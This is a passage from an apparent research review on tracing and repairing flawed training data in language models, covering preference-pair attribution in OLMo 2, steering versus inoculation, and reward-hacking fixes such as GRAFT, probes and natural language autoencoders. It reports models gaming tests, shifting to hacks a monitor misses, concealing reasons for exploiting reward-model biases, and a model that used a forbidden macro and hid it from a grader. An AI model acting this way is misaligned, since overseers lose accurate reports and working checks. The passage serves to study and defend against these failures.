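The fan fiction persisted even after the researchers deleted the pairs that most obviously taught it. One filter removed a whole cluster of prompts (0.3% of the dataset), and the other removed every pair that mentioned flatulence (0.1%). The ratings afterwards were 3.91 and 3.83, almost the same as the 3.87 with no repair.

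Bhalla and colleagues then searched the SFT data and found a much larger cluster of the same stories. The model had therefore learned to write them before DPO began. They argue that any remaining pairs that reward fan fiction in general could amplify these stories too, because the model treats the two as related. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One way to test it would be to remove the stories from the SFT data, repeat both stages of training, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

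Reward shaping also did little for sycophancy in general. Increasing the penalty brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before DPO, but increasing it further hardly reduced sycophancy and made general accuracy worse. This may be because the correction depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected scores, and the researchers found few pairs outside the physics cluster with clearly sycophantic responses. If the two responses in most pairs are about equally sycophantic, even a very large *k* produces only a small correction. Playfulness, by contrast, increased steadily with the strength of the shaping, though accuracy fell roughly in proportion.

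Bhalla and colleagues conclude that repairs need to account for how concepts relate. For instance, tables and bold type are both kinds of Markdown formatting, which is part of a broader assistant-like style. A future method might subtract the part of a table detector's score that reflects this general style and penalise only what remains.

### How steering and inoculation work

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested whether preventative steering and inoculation prompting explain a trait away. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on cruel and manipulative advice. For steering, they added an evil direction at one layer. For inoculation, they added one of three evil-inducing prompts, chosen at random, to each training example. A language model then rated the trained model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

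The score was 91.7 without a defence, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation. A random direction and neutral prompts gave almost no protection, so an arbitrary cue is not enough. Prompts that asked for sycophancy varied widely in effect, and some protected well against evil.

If a method explains the trait away, the evil responses should become easier to predict during training, which would lower the model's loss on them. Inoculation lowered the loss from 3.70 to 3.36. Steering raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random direction did. Weak steering lowered the loss slightly but protected less. The evil score was 63.3 at a steering strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. Steering therefore protects best at strengths where explaining away no longer describes its effect well.

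Overshooting is a better description. Grant and colleagues measured which way the training examples pushed the model's activations along the evil direction. The examples pushed them towards evil without a defence, barely moved them with inoculation, and pushed them away from evil with steering. The same thing happened in the numerical example, when steering added 5 and training had to push in the opposite direction.

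The reversal may also explain why steering can reduce a trait that a model already has. When the researchers continued training a model that was already highly evil, steering left its score 61 points lower than undefended training did. Inoculation made a difference of less than one point. Inoculation worked better with a single fixed prompt than with three, but still not as well as steering. In a moderately evil model, single prompts lowered the score from 34.3 to an average of 25.6, while steering lowered it to 2.1.

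The researchers tested whether the push matters by controlling it directly, without steering. Forcing it away from evil at every layer reduced the score from 90.0 to 0.5 after a shorter training run. But removing the part of the push along the evil direction left the score at 89.6, so the absence of that push is not enough to protect a model. Removing it during inoculation did not weaken the protection, so inoculation must work in some other way, which the researchers have not identified.

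Neither method is better in every case. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 0.9 with inoculation and 55.8 with steering. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering only reduced a trained tendency to invent facts from 99.3 to 86.0. Measuring the push before training helped predict, though imperfectly, whether steering would work. For example, it correctly predicted that an evil direction would protect against sycophancy but that a sycophancy direction would do little to protect against evil.

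### Losing harmless lessons

Flawed data may also contain things that the developer wants the model to learn. To test whether defences also block this learning, Grant and colleagues put every evil training response in capital letters. A perfectly selective defence would let the model learn to write in capitals without becoming evil. With no defence, 99.4% of the model's output was in capitals.

The researchers set the strength of each defence so that it blocked about half of this harmless habit, leaving capitals at 54.8% of the output with inoculation and 50.8% with steering. The main comparison above used the same strengths, so even a defence that left the evil score above 30 blocked about half of the harmless habit. Stronger settings blocked nearly all the evil, but also most of the capitals.

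The test was unusually hard because the two traits appeared together in every example. A model would normally also see the harmless trait in other examples, where no defence would interfere with learning it. A developer could make this more likely by adding a defence only to the examples that a detector flags.

Adding unrelated data can also interfere with what the training is meant to teach. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into their narrow training sets, and even one part web text to ten parts training data greatly reduced the traces in the activations. But in one small Llama model, it also weakened learning of the intended facts. This effect was smaller in the other two models.

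### Whether a repair generalises

A model may improve on a test of misbehaviour without behaving better elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude that showed this. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, reducing its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. New examples can therefore change behaviour well beyond their own subject, but their resemblance to the test is a poor guide to whether they will.

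Evidence from narrow datasets may not carry over to ordinary post-training. Minder and colleagues found that broad training for chat left few or none of the traces that narrow training did, and they warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic substitutes. For example, inoculation protected Qwen well against a dataset full of evil advice, but Bhalla and colleagues found that it did not consistently restore safeguards on realistic preference data. The experiments on Dolci and Tulu 3 are therefore better evidence of what a developer should expect.

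A fault can also survive only in certain contexts. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) after training, the model lost most of the evil that had remained despite the defence. A developer who tested the model only with the new system prompt would have overestimated the repair. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean, contrasting examples to flawed data can even strengthen a fault that appears only in a certain context. They also found that an inoculation prompt can become that context.

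The developer should therefore train on the full mixture as well as checking the flawed examples on their own, then test the model with ordinary prompts, with the system prompt from training, and with instructions that resemble any inoculation prompt.

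## A worked case: harmful compliance in OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is an earlier family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also developed Olmo 3. After supervised fine-tuning, its 7-billion-parameter model refused a range of harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them on their own but often complied when the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced this fault to particular preference pairs, edited the data and retrained the model. Their search began with the model's misbehavior, as it would for a developer who notices a problem after training. In the Dolci case, where DPO also weakened safeguards, the search began with the dataset.

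Nobody planted the fault, so the case is more realistic than tests on poisoned data. The work required the preference data and the model's checkpoints (saved copies) from before and after DPO, all of which Ai2 publishes. Ai2 (2026) argues that this access lets outsiders change one part of training and measure the effect, instead of guessing at causes from the finished model.

### Isolating the behaviour

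The researchers first noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real conversations with language models. They selected 120 prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, sampled 100 responses to each, and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judge which were harmful. The rate of harmful responses rose sharply from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, but only when the formatting instruction was present. For one request, adding a 50-word limit raised the DPO model's compliance from 0% to 95%, while the SFT model refused both versions every time.

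A word limit doesn't make a request any less harmful, so it should have no bearing on whether the model refuses. To represent the fault inside the model, the researchers built a probe, in this case a single vector:

1. Generate 8,000 harmful requests with another language model, Grok 4, and attach one to three of 12 formatting instructions to each.
2. Sample 100 responses from each checkpoint, with and without the instructions, and score them for toxicity.
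3. Keep only the prompts where the DPO model gave harmful responses with the instructions, and where the other three combinations of checkpoint and prompt gave none. This left 150 prompts.
4. For each prompt, run the DPO model's response and the SFT model's response through the SFT checkpoint. Average the activations over each response, then subtract the SFT response's average from the DPO response's.
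5. Average the 150 differences.

As a check, they steered the SFT model with this vector. The model began to comply with many harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but its responses to harmful requests without one hardly changed. The vector therefore captured something more specific than willingness to answer harmful requests.

### Scoring the preference pairs

The DPO dataset has about 378,000 pairs. For each one, the researchers averaged the SFT checkpoint's activations over the chosen response and over the rejected response, and subtracted the second average from the first. They compared the resulting vector *d* with the probe *p* by cosine similarity:

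similarity = (p · d) / (length of p × length of d)

Suppose the chosen response has average activations of (2, 1) and the rejected one has (1, 1). The difference is (1, 0). If the probe is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The difference and the probe both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is also 0.6. Swapping the labels would change the difference to (−1, 0) and the similarity to −0.6.

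The score resembles projection difference, but it compares the chosen response with the rejected one instead of the model's own. It also ignores the size of the difference. A chosen response at (1.1, 1) would also score 0.6, although it barely differs from the rejected one.

### Reading both ends of the list

The highest similarity was 0.59. In each of the top five pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude, sexual or mocking request and the rejected response refused. Many of the other top-ranked prompts also contained detailed instructions about tone and format. In the bottom five pairs, with similarities down to −0.63, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied.

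The way Ai2 built the dataset may explain how such pairs got in. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The answer with the best grade became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. A grader that gives credit for following instructions may mark down a refusal when the prompt contains many instructions.

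Xiao and Aranguri describe the top-ranked pairs as often mislabelled. That is a judgement about what the model should refuse, and it needs care because the ranking separates compliance from refusal but doesn't establish which was right. For example, one response at the bottom of the list refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme, which most people would consider harmless.

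### Editing the data and retraining

The researchers tried three edits, each time repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint and testing the result on the 120 prompts. The reductions are relative to a model retrained on the unedited data.

| Edit | Pairs affected | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked pairs | 30,000 | 63% |
| Swap the labels of the top-ranked pairs | 30,000 | 78% |
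| Drop four of the 20 source models | Every pair with a response from one of them | 84% |

If 40 of every 100 responses were harmful before the repair, about 15 would still be harmful after removal, 9 after swapping and 6 after dropping the four sources. None of the edits fully restored the SFT model's behaviour.

As a control, the researchers also removed equal numbers of random pairs. This control suits the first edit better than the third. If all 20 source models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 139,000. The real number depends on how often each model's answers appeared in the data, but the 84% may be partly due to the amount of data removed, as well as to its source.

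To choose the four models, the researchers calculated what share of each model's chosen responses fell in the top 3,000 pairs. They did this with four versions of the ranking, and each produced a different set of models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 differences separately and keeps the highest similarity. With this variant, a pair that closely matches one example of the fault ranks high even if it differs from the average.

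### Comparison with a judge and with gradients

The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. In the first, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers ranked pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. Asking GPT-5-mini to consider instruction-following as well made no significant difference. The second, LESS, ranks examples by their gradients. The researchers trained a small set of added parameters on 5% of the data, computed how each preference pair would change them, and looked for pairs whose effect resembled that of training on harmful responses to the 150 prompts.

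The probe reduced the behaviour most when 30,000 pairs were removed or swapped, but the judge and the gradient method both did better for the smallest removals. The pairs the probe ranked highest were mostly crude comedy, which may be less related to the test prompts than the pairs the judge rated most toxic are. These results give no reason to prefer the probe to a developer who wants to delete as little data as possible.

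The judge was outperformed at the larger size even though the same model, GPT-5-mini, also decided which responses counted as harmful in the final test. Recognising harmful text and predicting its effect on training are different tasks. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared a safety classifier with influence functions after fine-tuning Olmo 3 on a mixture of good and bad advice. The classifier separated the two kinds of advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for the influence scores, yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with the classifier.

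Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 covers 12 hours on one H100 processor but not the cost of building the probe. The search for the 150 prompts required 3.2 million responses, at 100 per prompt from two checkpoints, with and without formatting instructions, and GPT-5-mini scored them all. The judge scored about 756,000 responses to rank the dataset. At the same price per response, scoring the 3.2 million would cost about $2,100, although they were probably shorter and a more economical search could have used far fewer.

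For a single fault, the judge may therefore take the least work overall, since it needs only a written instruction. The probe is more attractive when a developer has several faults to trace. The difference vectors for the 378,000 pairs don't depend on the fault, so the developer can store them and compare them with each new probe using very little computation, whereas a judge would have to read the data again.

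### How good the repair was

The 120 test prompts came from real users and were separate from the 150 used to build the probe. However, the researchers had already used the test prompts to choose the probe's layer from 11 candidates. This probably matters little, but a fresh test set would be better.

The prompts also share a narrow format, usually a harmful request followed by an instruction in brackets. Xiao and Aranguri tested the retrained models with two instructions per prompt from a more varied pool and saw the same general trends, but on only 10 prompts. This is weak evidence that the repair works for formatting instructions in general, and it doesn't show whether the repair works when a harmful request is disguised in other ways, such as fiction.

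A model could pass the test by ignoring all formatting instructions or by refusing anything that sounds risky, so the researchers checked for both. Removing pairs had no noticeable effect on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, so the model hadn't stopped following formatting instructions. On XSTest, which measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, both removal and swapping made the model refuse slightly more. (The increase from removal is reported in the appendix, while the main text reports that removal did no harm on XSTest.) A more direct test would use harmless but rude requests with formatting instructions, since those resemble the refused television review.

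The only other capability tested was maths. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, held steady after pairs were removed, fell slightly as more pairs were swapped, and did not change significantly after sources were dropped. The three benchmarks do not cover general knowledge or much else that losing tens of thousands of pairs might affect.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report, describes another stage after DPO, in which the released OLMo 2 models were trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems and on prompts with constraints that a program can check. Rewarding a model for meeting constraints might revive a tendency to put them before safety, so a developer should test the repair again after that stage.

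### Beyond one model

OLMo 2 32B developed the same fault more strongly, but the researchers repaired only the 7B model. Another model family might not learn the fault from this dataset, or might learn it from different pairs. When Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo, Qwen and Llama models on identical sets of bad advice, all of the models became misaligned, but the most influential examples varied by family and size. Influence scores from one family helped to filter data for another, though less well than the model's own scores. The 30,000 pairs ranked highest for OLMo 2 7B are therefore a reasonable starting point for filtering another model's data.

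Refusal may also be unusually easy to repair. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a similar experiment on 25,000 SFT examples for Olmo 3. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples generally did no more than random removal to reduce habits such as using bold type, though refusal was the main exception. Many of the other habits appeared even when the model trained only on coding problems, which suggests that SFT brought out tendencies the model already had.

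### Clustering without a named behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find faults without knowing what to look for. They took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and computed the difference between the DPO and SFT models' responses to each one. They then made a table of the similarities between these differences and the difference vectors of a random sample of training pairs. To place related prompts and pairs together, they reordered the table's rows and columns using Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups.

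One cluster reflected changes in formatting and another wordier greetings. Two clusters contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. Only some of these requests had formatting instructions, and the researchers don't claim that clustering alone would have led them to the original fault. Clustering also requires a trained DPO model, which the searches of Dolci don't.

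In one of the two harmful clusters, the chosen responses complied, as expected. In the other they refused, so those pairs should have taught the model the opposite of what it learned. *Where do LLM values come from* applies the same scoring to Olmo 3 and objects that the scoring doesn't explain why the opposing pairs failed to prevent the behaviour. Retraining shows only that the high-ranked pairs contributed to the behaviour.

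### When to filter, swap or drop a source

Swapping labels is a stronger edit than removing pairs because it adds evidence for the right behaviour as well as removing evidence for the wrong one. Suppose 100 pairs favour complying with a harmful request and 70 favour refusing. Removing 40 of the first kind leaves 60 against 70, a margin of 10 for refusal. Swapping those 40 instead gives 60 against 110, a margin of 50. *Where do LLM values come from* offers some support from Olmo 3, where swapping every label in a reduced DPO set strengthened values associated with refusal. This shift was larger and more predictable than the shift from training on the original labels.

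But a swap trains the model to prefer the whole of the formerly rejected response. That makes sense when the response is a sound refusal of a request the model should refuse. If the request was harmless, the swap teaches needless refusal. If both responses were unsafe, the swap only replaces one bad example with another, so filtering is better. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that a model became much safer after DPO when the researchers removed pairs whose responses were both unsafe or both safe. Swapping can also turn a correct answer into a rejected one, which may be why maths scores fell as the number of swaps grew.

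A developer can combine the two edits by reading a sample of pairs at several depths in the ranking, swapping labels down to the point where the rejected response is no longer clearly better in nearly every pair, and filtering out the doubtful pairs below it. Nobody can read all 30,000 pairs closely, but reading a few hundred would show roughly where swapping starts to mislabel pairs.

Dropping a source makes sense when the developer knows which model wrote each response and the faulty pairs are concentrated in a few models' output. It can remove faulty pairs that the ranking missed, but it also removes many good ones. The remaining sources are still mixed together, which may itself be a problem. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models on preference pairs built in several ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts. The models resisted jailbreaks best when both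 responses in each pair came from the model being trained, and worst when the chosen response came from a stronger model. Using responses from pools of 6 or 11 models gave results in between.

In pairs that set GPT-4o's answers against the model's own, a simple classifier could easily tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, which suggests that the models were learning differences in style instead of safety. Scores on general benchmarks were similar however the researchers built the pairs, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. If dropping a source doesn't help enough, a developer could use the model itself to generate new pairs of responses to the affected prompts, and have a reward model or a person choose between the two responses in each pair.

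## Applying the method to reward hacking

The preference pairs behind OLMo 2 existed before training began, so Xiao and Aranguri could rank all of them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new training examples throughout the run. With GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for language models, the model makes several attempts at each task and a reward function scores them. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, and the updated model produces the next batch. A developer therefore never has a complete list of examples to search, and a hack that is rare early in the run may become common later.

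The flaw that allows reward hacking is usually in the reward function, the tests that check the answer, or the model's environment. Suppose ten attempts at a coding task include one honest solution, four that use hack A, one that uses hack B, and four failures. The honest solution and the hacks each earn 1 point and the failures earn 0, so the average is 0.6 and each successful attempt scores 0.4 above it. If the developer detects hack A and reduces its reward to 0, the average falls to 0.2. The honest solution and hack B now each score 0.8 above the average, so penalizing hack A encourages hack B as much as the honest solution.

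Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed such a replacement in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. The model writes its answer as code, along with a test, and earns full reward if the answer passes that test. It can therefore hack the task by returning a test that always passes, by dropping the rule about using each number once, or by substituting an easier problem.

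At the start of reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7% of its attempts and dropped the rule in 1.6%. The researchers penalised attempts flagged by a monitor that detected every always-passing test and nothing else. The model stopped using such tests but learned to drop the rule in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. Similarly, a developer who tested UrbanCars only for the repaired shortcut would have missed the growing reliance on the other one.

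### The five steps when the model makes its own data

| Step | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Find a suspect cue | Sample attempts throughout the run and search their text or activations |
| Confirm that the model uses it | Close the loophole, or change what the model is told about the reward, and see whether it behaves differently |
| Decide whether it is illegitimate | Decide whether the attempt did the task or only satisfied the scorer |
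| Change the data or training | Correct the reward, tests or environment, or limit what the model learns from hacked attempts |
| Test the new model | Use some tasks that can't be hacked and others that allow hacks the monitor misses |

The last step has to begin before training ends, because a repair can succeed in one batch and fail a few hundred batches later. The first step needs a method fast enough to keep up with training. People can't read millions of long attempts, and having a second language model judge them all is slow and expensive.

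### An internal signal of reward hacking

A probe takes much less compute, because it only does a small calculation on activations the model has already computed. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for this purpose. Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks of multi-step tasks. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

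Those rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently, which is clearly a hack. But they also include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, and a model could do either and still solve the task honestly.

To find the signal, Goodfire computed a concept direction from simple artificial code examples, using Chen and colleagues' method for persona vectors. It then searched for internet text that strongly activated this direction. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a network that converted aerial photographs into maps and hid information in its output for later use. Neither passage resembles a coding exercise, which suggests that the direction represents the general idea of gaming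 a measure.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks that language models missed when reading the hacking model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. This generalization is essential in reinforcement learning because a model may find a hack that nobody has labelled. But a probe could also respond to things that accompany hacking, such as discussion of tests. Running the probes on honest attempts at tasks that mention hidden tests would be a useful control.

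Goodfire's title makes the stronger claim that models "know" when they are hacking. But a probe can read a property that has no effect on the output, as with the watermark unit in the bird classifier. Steering the model along the probe's direction and measuring the change in its hacking rate would show whether the hacking depends on that direction.

Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause a run when hacking begins, and to find broken environments and impossible tasks. The second use is closer to repairing training data. If a probe fires on 90 of 100 attempts at one task and on 5 of 100 at a similar one, a developer should inspect the first task's tests before training on it further.

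### Turning activations into text

A probe has to be built for a particular behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead describe activations in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation vector and writes a short description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training minimises

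loss = average of (distance between the activation and its reconstruction)²

The Anthropic researchers first trained both models on summaries of text, which kept the descriptions readable. Their finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The clearest success involved language switching. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the user wrote "vodka", the first plausible clue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it.

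The researchers therefore suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, which could teach a model to guess a user's native language from faint cues and reply in it. This finding strongly supports the explanation, though retraining without those examples would test it directly.

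A second case, which the researchers call answer thrashing, also came from training data. Opus 4.6 would work out that an answer was 24, then repeatedly write 48. The researchers had suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and the NLA helped them trace the behaviour to its origin in the data.

Two other cases are closer to reward hacking, but the researchers did not trace either to training data. In one, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had calculated beforehand, and results from a separate method for tracing influence through the network supported this. In the other, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable indicating that it had used none. The descriptions referred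 to misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not.

A toy experiment gives causal evidence that such descriptions can reflect what drives a model's answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but put a formula rewarding even ones in the system prompt. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA's description to refer to a penalty instead of a reward, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. Odd answers became much more common. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

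NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. A description of text about Korean historical records might name a king whom the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens, because each description takes about 500. A developer might therefore use a probe to watch the whole run and an NLA to investigate a few strange attempts.

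### Biases in reward models

For open-ended tasks, developers often use a reward model, a network trained on preference pairs to predict which response people would choose. If people tended to choose longer, more polished or more flattering answers, the reward model can learn those qualities as shortcuts. Reinforcement learning then rewards them on every new prompt. The votes against refusals that Movva and colleagues found on LMArena could affect a reward model in the same way. Some repairs act on the reward model itself. For example, *ODIN*, which Ward and colleagues cite, isolates the reward model's bias towards length.

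Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an automated auditor could discover that a model was exploiting such biases. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictional study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as one for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal its reasons.

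Auditors with an NLA could identify this root cause without seeing any of the training data, even though the NLA's training text did not include the fictional documents. An SAE trained on the same kind of general text did not reliably help. The NLA helped auditors connect a bias to the idea of exploiting a reward model, but it did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found. When the auditors could search only the pretraining data, they often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. An ordinary text search may therefore be enough for a developer who knows where to look.

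### OpenAI's goblins

Bhalla and colleagues planted goblins in Dolci deliberately, but OpenAI's models accidentally acquired a habit of mentioning them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the mentions clustered in conversations where users had selected a "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, on average about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

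Investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher. This is strong evidence of a flaw in the reward, although those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways. A developer could test the effect of a word directly by scoring the same answer with and without it, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the copyright tag onto an image of a car.

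OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of these creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. Some of the model's outputs then became fine-tuning data, which made the habit stronger. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so deleting every example that mentioned a creature would have removed good ones too.

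OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered that personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and told the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

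The instruction suppresses the habit without changing what the model learned. The deeper repair came too late for GPT-5.5, so we can't use that model to judge whether the repair works. The investigators found the cause by comparing outputs and rewards, without looking at activations. A developer should try this comparison first when the behaviour involves a distinctive word, because the word is easy to count. Searching the model's internals is more useful when the behaviour has no such marker.

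### Correcting the environment or discarding attempts

In Countdown, the obvious repair is to score answers with a test that the model can't edit. Ward and colleagues had such a test but used it only for evaluation, because they wanted to study cases where developers can't specify the correct reward. If a better test is available, developers should use it first, since it also blocks hacks that no monitor has detected.

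A developer who can't correct the scorer can discard the attempts that a monitor flags, or relabel them as failures, which amounts to a reward penalty. Ward and colleagues compared discarding with penalties in six small environments, using the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" when the question was about colour. The monitor detected three of the four bonus words but not "indeed". When penalised for detected hacks, the model consistently added "indeed". Across the six environments, both discarding and penalising nearly eliminated the detectable hacks but left high rates of the undetectable ones.

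Fixing the tests in one environment may also leave a model's more general strategy unchanged. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A language model could similarly learn to look for whatever its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what they believed the grader wanted.

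Training on more kinds of task may not solve the problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) uses a mathematical framework for which traits spread during reinforcement learning to predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. However, variety can help when the added training teaches safe behaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, a summary of a 2025 study of reward hacking, lists varied safety training among three measures that kept hacking from leading to broader misbehaviour. The other two were preventing the hacks and inoculation prompting, which in this case meant presenting hacking as acceptable during training.

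Inoculation can therefore limit the harm from a hack that a developer fails to prevent, but it is less dependable for removing the hack itself. In Countdown, inoculation prompting and preventative steering both reduced hacking without eliminating it, and both led to lower scores on the intended task than Ward and colleagues' proposed method.

### Confining what the model learns from hacks

That method is Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning, or GRAFT. It keeps the original network frozen and adds two sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to remove after training. Both are active while the model attempts the target tasks, but each attempt updates them differently:

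- update to the kept part = learning from unflagged attempts
- update to the removable part = learning from unflagged attempts + 2 × learning from flagged attempts

The monitor never changes the reward for an attempt at the target task. It only determines which parameters the attempt updates, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding the monitor. Because the kept part must eventually work alone, GRAFT also trains it alone in a second environment, called the anchor. For Countdown, the anchor was a set of programming problems where these hacks were impossible.

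At the end of training, the developer deletes the removable part. In Countdown, the full model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of attempts. After deletion, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the game that did not allow hacking, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training, which was about as good as the best other method. When the researchers ignored the monitor and let every attempt update both parts, deleting one of them left a hacking rate of about 22%, so deletion alone doesn't explain the result.

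GRAFT should work only if removing part of the model also affects undetected hacks, and Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it might. In Countdown, the full model was already earning reward from detectable hacks, so other hacks would have added little reward. This can't explain the result in some of the small environments, where undetectable hacks continued throughout training. There, the removable part may have made these hacks likely enough that they caused little further learning, which is how an inoculation prompt is meant to work. Or it may have absorbed most of the learning they caused. The researchers consider their evidence for the last two explanations limited.

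They also tried a version for supervised fine-tuning on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Half of its training examples were coding attempts that hacked the task, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those as hacks. They then gave the trained model 99 new tasks with exploitable tests and told it in the prompt to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT produced no hacks, compared with about 30% for both the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without the monitor's labels to separate the updates, the rate was about 80%.

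Zero out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and the researchers trained only one model with each method. A model that won't cheat when told to is ignoring an instruction, which isn't always desirable. Without the prompt to cheat, most methods hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. The version that ignored the labels solved more tasks correctly.

GRAFT can also damage the intended skill. If the full model learns to hack every attempt, it never produces an honest solution for the kept part to learn from. Useful knowledge may also end up in the removable part and be lost when that part is removed. In the small environments, leaving out the hack-free anchor reduced performance on the intended task to near zero in two cases and below the starting model's in a third, though it made no significant difference in Countdown. Developers may struggle to find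 such an anchor for realistic work.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often developers need GRAFT. They stress that they used small models and simple monitors. The largest model they trained with reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters, and each attempt was a single response. They did not test language models as monitors in those experiments, although developers would probably use them in practice.

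A related method needs no labelled attempts. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes using artificial examples to give one added part of the model a tendency to hack before training starts, in the hope that this part will absorb what the model later learns about hacking. This suppressed about 63% of hacking, while methods that use labels suppressed almost all of it. The method could still be useful for hacks that nobody knows how to label.

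### Features as rewards

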